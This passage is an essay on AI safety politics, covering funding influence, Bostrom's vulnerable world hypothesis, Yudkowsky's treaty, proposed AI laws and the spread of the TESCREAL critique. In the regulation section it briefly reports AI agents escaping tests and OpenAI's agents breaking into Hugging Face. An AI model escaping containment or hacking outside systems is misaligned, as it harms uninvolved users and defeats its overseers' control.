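Later events have given little support to the headline's claim that the network "took over Washington". *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes a later Politico report on a counter-campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen's firm and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, said in 2024 that he would need to know what the threat was before legislating. Frazier (2024) also doubted how much influence the community had in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. Congress has not passed a licensing law in the three years since Politico's article.

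### How funding could steer research

A funder can change a field without telling anyone what to conclude, by hiring people who already share its concerns, training students in its favourite methods, or leaving some questions unfunded. A recruitment post for Coefficient, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that most of the available capital depends on a "tiny number" of advisers, and that a new one would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If those few advisers share a blind spot, much of the field may come to share it.

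AI safety is especially open to this problem because nobody can easily tell whether a grant has worked. A malaria charity can count deaths, but Campos and Schiff point out that a funder trying to prevent extinction has to use indirect signs of success, which often depend on its own theory of the danger. For example, some people in the field think Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI helped speed up AGI. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety.

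There is good evidence that funding affects which organisations exist. Berger says that groups like Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be deceptive, "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. There is also some evidence that funders avoid certain kinds of advocacy. In the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, a participant reports the activist Holly Elmore's claim that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence inside the companies. This is one campaigner's view, and Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. But his fund says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI, and in 2026 it left out some applications that its evaluators had recommended.

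It is much harder to show that money changed what researchers study. Silva and Oduro attribute AI safety's rise partly to "political and monetary influence", but they counted papers without tracing who funded them. Researchers who already feared extinction may have sought out donors who agreed with them. A better test would compare people who narrowly won grants with people who narrowly missed them, to see whether they went on to study different topics. The collapse of FTX allows another test, since some researchers lost their funding for reasons unrelated to their work.

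### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The worry about power goes beyond who pays. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we have no way of putting a ball back. The argument then goes roughly like this:

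1. Nuclear weapons happen to be hard to make. Physics might have let anyone make one at home, for example by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.
2. A few people would use such a weapon whatever the consequences. If they made up one person in ten million, there would be about 800 in the world.
3. Governments cannot currently watch people closely enough to stop all of them, or reliably solve problems that require every country to cooperate. Bostrom calls this, together with the variety of human motives, the "semi-anarchic default condition".
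4. If technology keeps advancing, we may therefore reach a point where devastation is extremely likely unless we leave that condition. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. (This step is the hypothesis.)
5. Stopping all dangerous research, or changing everyone's motives, would be very difficult. The general solutions left are extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

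Policing would not deal with every black ball, because two countries might each have a strong reason to strike first, or billions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. Bostrom bases his case for global governance mainly on dangers like these.

He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to illustrate what policing might require. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, computers analyse the recordings, and "freedom officers" decide whether to send help or the police. He chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how a government could abuse the system.

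He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though critics sometimes present this scenario as his plan. Even if the hypothesis is true, he says, it gives us a reason for surveillance that we must weigh against other reasons. He warns that a world government could become a permanent tyranny, and that even building the system in readiness is risky because somebody might switch it on. But he still takes the hypothesis seriously, and thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

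The reservations could easily outweigh the argument. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose there is a 10% chance of drawing a black ball this century, and the panopticon would eliminate that risk but create a 15% chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, we should not build the panopticon. Step 5 is also too pessimistic if defences such as vaccines can improve as quickly as weapons.

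### Yudkowsky's treaty

Yudkowsky's proposal covers only AI, but he does want governments to adopt it. When the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip, and set a limit on computing power that fell as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

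Yudkowsky was asking governments, not individuals, to act. After the attack on Altman's home, he insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", Religion News Service reports. Still, most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. Under his plan, people in a country that had refused to sign could die because other governments had accepted his estimate of the danger, and their deaths would serve no purpose if that estimate were wrong.

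### Rule by experts

Critics on the left mostly fear that the companies will gain from such proposals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that safety advocates were in effect telling lawmakers, "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." Silva and Oduro complain that the companies design their safety frameworks internally, without public deliberation. Critics on the right, such as Thiel, fear world government more. The programmer Jeremy Howard combined the two worries in a 2023 essay, arguing that if only licensed organisations may use the most powerful AI, they will gain enormous power over everyone else.

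Some of what safety advocates say encourages this suspicion. Berger told Smith that philanthropy should support "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but might not win a vote. This is a reasonable defence of paying for malaria nets, but a weaker one of paying for advice on laws that everyone must obey. RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory* describes a talk on when governments should defer to AI risk experts. The speaker argues that the possible losses are so large that we should assume the worried researchers are broadly correct. But any group that predicts a large enough catastrophe could claim deference on the same grounds.

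Legislators are considering much milder measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three American proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The European Union already has similar powers, as The Next Web reported in August 2026.

| Proposal | Whom it would restrict | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
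| Bostrom's scenario | Everyone | Constant surveillance |
| Yudkowsky's treaty | Anyone with many AI chips, in any country | A ban, with military force as a last resort |
| FRONTIER Act | AI developers | Evaluations and blocking of dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | AI developers | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | AI developers | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
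| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Evaluations, limits on sales, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the four legislative measures would put ordinary people under surveillance or authorise an attack on another country, and elected legislators could repeal any of them. The charge of authoritarianism fits Bostrom's scenario and part of Yudkowsky's treaty, but it describes these measures poorly. The EU's law may even be too weak. Reuters has reported that the European Commission plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems, but some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests.

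The power to block a model could still be abused. If the MONITOR Act had been in force during Trump's quarrel with Anthropic, his administration might have delayed approval of the company's next model. Published standards, deadlines and appeals to a court would reduce this risk, whichever party was in power.

Supporters reply that licensing and inspection are normal for dangerous technology. Airlines can carry passengers only in certified aircraft, drug companies need approval before they sell a new medicine, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons. Few people consider this tyranny. The comparison is good but incomplete, because general AI systems are much harder to test than a wing or a drug. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely more on its own judgement.

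The alternative is to leave that judgement to unelected executives. Berger says "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and many of the critics agree with him. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose users had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment. OpenAI then chose two outside organisations to analyse the attack. One was Redwood, which had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Redwood may have done the job very well, but a public investigator would have answered to an elected government and would not have needed OpenAI's invitation or Moskovitz's money.

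## How the critique has spread and been used

Newspapers were using the word TESCREAL almost a year before Gebru and Torres published their paper. Torres explained it on Twitter in March 2023, and a Business Insider profile of Altman mentioned it at the end of April. The Washington Spectator published Dave Troy's article about it on 1 May. On 10 May, Anjana Ahuja wrote in the Financial Times that we need to examine the beliefs of today's technology leaders. Torres's explanation in Truthdig appeared only in June, so the first readers had little except social media posts to check these articles against.

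The word soon spread abroad. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November, Alexandre Piccard wrote in Le Monde about the doomers' defeat, and Stross's article in Scientific American followed in December. In January 2024 the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argued in the British magazine Prospect that people who count only the movement's own goals can justify projects that do harm now, for example by damaging the environment. Over the next year, Charlie Hebdo in France, Vrye Weekblad in South Africa, and public radio in New Zealand and Canada covered the idea. Danyl McLauchlan, who discussed it on Radio New Zealand, was only partly convinced. He said that some people in these groups do want to engineer superhumans, but that effective altruists, who generally want to help the poor, are astounded to be counted as part of a eugenics conspiracy.

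Most of this was commentary, not investigative reporting. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, complains that only "a handful of journalists" are aware of the movement, and names Kelsey Piper, Shakeel Hashim and Ezra Klein. Hashim used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Piper led an effective altruism student group at Stanford.

Academic use of the critique varies widely. In 2024, Gina Helfrich drew on it in the journal *AI and Ethics* to argue that people should stop calling the most advanced models "frontier AI", which is close to the use Gebru and Torres had in mind. Neşe Devenot applied it to a much more distant subject in the *Journal of Psychedelic Studies*, calling the TESCREAL bundle the "backbone" of a worldview that leads financial and technology elites to promote psychedelic drugs as treatments for mental illness. But Torres's own test for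 a TESCREAList is wanting to create posthumans, and an investor can hope to profit from psychedelics without wanting that. Used this way, the word means little more than "rich people in technology". Other scholars, such as Lazar, reject the critique as polemical.

### *Ghost in the Machine*

In January 2026 the Sundance Film Festival screened *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary in which Valerie Veatch argues that AI and Silicon Valley grew out of eugenics. It opens with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and shut down after it began praising Hitler. Veatch then goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson, who tried to measure differences between races, and follows the story through Shockley to Musk. She interviews Bender, Rushkoff and the historian Becca Lewis, among others.

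Engadget's *Sundance doc 'Ghost in the Machine' draws a damning line* finds the film's case convincing and suggests that Shockley's ideas could have influenced McCarthy. This is unlikely, because McCarthy named the field at Dartmouth College in 1955, years before Shockley began his campaign. Tay is good evidence for the simpler point that a program that learns from what people write online will repeat the worst of it, regardless of what Pearson believed.

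TheWrap's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ Review* (2026) was even more enthusiastic, and complained only that Veatch uses AI-generated images in a film that urges people to reject AI. InSession Film's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ is Already Behind the Times* (2026) gave it a D+. That reviewer admired the research and liked the on-screen corner label that identifies real footage, but found the film overcrowded, too long at two hours, and partly out of date, with government memes more than a year old. Engadget noted that Veatch leaves no room for AI's possible benefits, which makes the film easy for enthusiasts to dismiss. None of the three reviewers mentions TESCREAL, so the acronym was probably not what they remembered.

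### Two politics, one label

Nathalie Maréchal wrote her September 2026 essay for people who work on technology policy. She says she used to think these ideas were too outlandish to be worth debating, but changed her mind in 2025 because "the kooks are now in power". She describes an "AI cult" whose members want machines to replace human labour and rule by a few rich men to replace democracy. She calls the combination of this cult and the Dark Enlightenment technofascism. Her main example is Musk, whom she blames for spreading hate speech and destroying foreign aid programmes.

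Some of Maréchal's colleagues in civil society dislike the acronym, and she is happy to use Becker's or Rushkoff's terms instead. She also thinks the silence of politicians and the press discourages policy staff from raising the subject, because the staff assume people would be talking about it if it mattered. Maréchal supports the critique, so her account is fairly good evidence that it had not got far in Washington or Brussels.

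A month later, the editor Eric Sammons introduced the same acronym to readers of Crisis, a conservative Catholic magazine. Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, credits Gebru and Torres, but his objection is theological. He calls the movement "an ape of Catholicism". Most of its leaders do not believe in an afterlife, he says, so they want to build heaven on Earth, with technology as the saviour. He also says that a strict longtermist sees no moral difference between a baby in front of you and someone who might live in 1,000 years. Many longtermists hold a less harsh view; MacAskill, for example, allows that we may have stronger duties to people close to us.

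Sammons objects to TESCREAL, which he sees as a religion, but not to religion in general. He could accept all of Torres's description of it and still disagree with Torres about almost everything in American politics. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026), Torres celebrates the gains that progressives and democratic socialists made in the November elections.

Sammons also uses the acronym to explain why Altman and Amodei keep building something they say could destroy us. A more ordinary explanation is that each thinks his rivals will build it anyway and trusts himself more than he trusts them.

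### The quarrel between ethics and safety

AI ethics and AI safety researchers were already at odds when the acronym appeared. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in the same month as Torres's Twitter thread, and several ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing. The acronym also gave them a way to say where they thought these priorities had come from.

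*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024; first posted in 2023) collects the complaints that AI ethics and AI safety researchers make about each other. It lists TESCREAL among the attacks on safety researchers' integrity, along with elitism and conflicts of interest. Some ethics researchers think the TESCREAL ideologies make the whole safety agenda illegitimate. Safety researchers call the charge unfair and complain that ethics researchers answer them with insults, such as "fearmongering", instead of arguments.

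Bristow and colleagues think one of the main disagreements is a factual one, about how likely people are to build AI systems they can't control. This also affects how much the two sides trust each other, because people who think such systems are practically impossible will naturally question the motives of those who warn about them. Bristow and colleagues also find that both sides support many of the same policies and think technology companies neglect their responsibilities. Many researchers belong to neither side.

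Two later studies tried to measure the split. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and looked at who had written papers together:

- 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. The two groups are of similar size, so random pairing would give about 50%.
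- Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other in the network of co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was 21.5%.
- The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields.

Most of the concentration in the last figure comes from the way researchers collaborate in general, since it was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Roytburg and Miller also found that 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, which suggests that the fields are less separate than the 83.1% implies. We would need the same numbers for other neighbouring fields to judge how unusual the split is. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but co-authorship data can't show why people stay apart, or whether the TESCREAL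 critique made any difference.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers on how far each one engaged with the other field's views and combined them with its own. They found that 95.4% did not seriously engage with the other field. Another 72 papers put the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 rejected the other field outright, which the researchers call "radical confrontation". Those 32 comprised about 26 of the ethics papers (1.48%) and about six of the safety papers (0.34%).

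Ethics researchers were therefore more than four times as likely to attack the other field, but hardly anyone on either side did so in print. The exact numbers are uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a sample by hand, they agreed only moderately with the model at first, and agreed more after reading its reasons and revising some of their own scores. Their study also leaves out social media, where much of the quarrel takes place. In research papers, at least, the usual attitude is indifference. That is a pity, because both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how to test models properly and whose values they should follow.

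### The campaign against effective altruists

In September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and others warned about the pace of AI development, the Trump administration stepped up its attacks on effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations that want tougher regulation. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, describe an effort to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". In the Spanish-language press, ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that the administration regards effective altruism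 as a sectarian "farce" that threatens America's lead over China.

Michael, like Gebru and Torres, explains people's fear of AI by their ideology, but there is no good evidence that he or his colleagues borrowed the argument from them. None of these remarks mentions TESCREAL or eugenics, and the administration's main argument is that regulation would help China. The administration already had its own reasons to dislike Anthropic, and it wants to build advanced AI quickly, which Gebru and Torres oppose. The acronym would also be awkward for Trump's allies to use, because it covers Musk and Andreessen as well as Yudkowsky.

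Forlini thinks that opponents of regulation are using the culture war to discredit worries about AI before those worries lead to new laws. Effective altruists are an easy target because most lean left, and 75% of respondents in a 2024 survey were white and 69% were men. The campaign has not obviously worked. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. But without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell whether the attacks changed anyone's mind.

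Critics on the left were attacking effective altruism in the same weeks. Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, wrote in The Nation that the movement has far worse faults than the doomerism Trump complains about. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called the movement a "dangerous cult" and warned that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres also counts Amodei among the very first effective altruists, although Scribner notes that Amodei has never identified as one.

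Some writers did use the acronym. Mathur (2026) used it in *P(doom)*, an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, to explain the Pentagon's posts. Wallens (2026) used it in *Red Lines* to argue that technology executives and former employees are concealing reactionary aims when they warn of an AI apocalypse. Her politics are very different from Michael's, but anyone, including a politician who opposes a safety bill, could use either argument to dismiss a warning without finding out whether it is true.

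Singer (2026), whose work inspired effective altruism, defends the movement in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. He quotes a White House memo that accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families", a dig at their concern for animals. He replies that donors have given $1.4 billion through GiveWell to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, at about $4,100 per life. This answers the memo well but does little to answer Michael or Torres, who are mainly worried about what effective altruists do with AI.

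There is little sign so far that the TESCREAL critique has changed any law. Torres is founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute", which in early November had no name or website, and hopes to influence the young progressives about to enter Congress. These progressives may be willing to listen, but Torres will have competition from Yudkowsky, whom Bernie Sanders already listens to.
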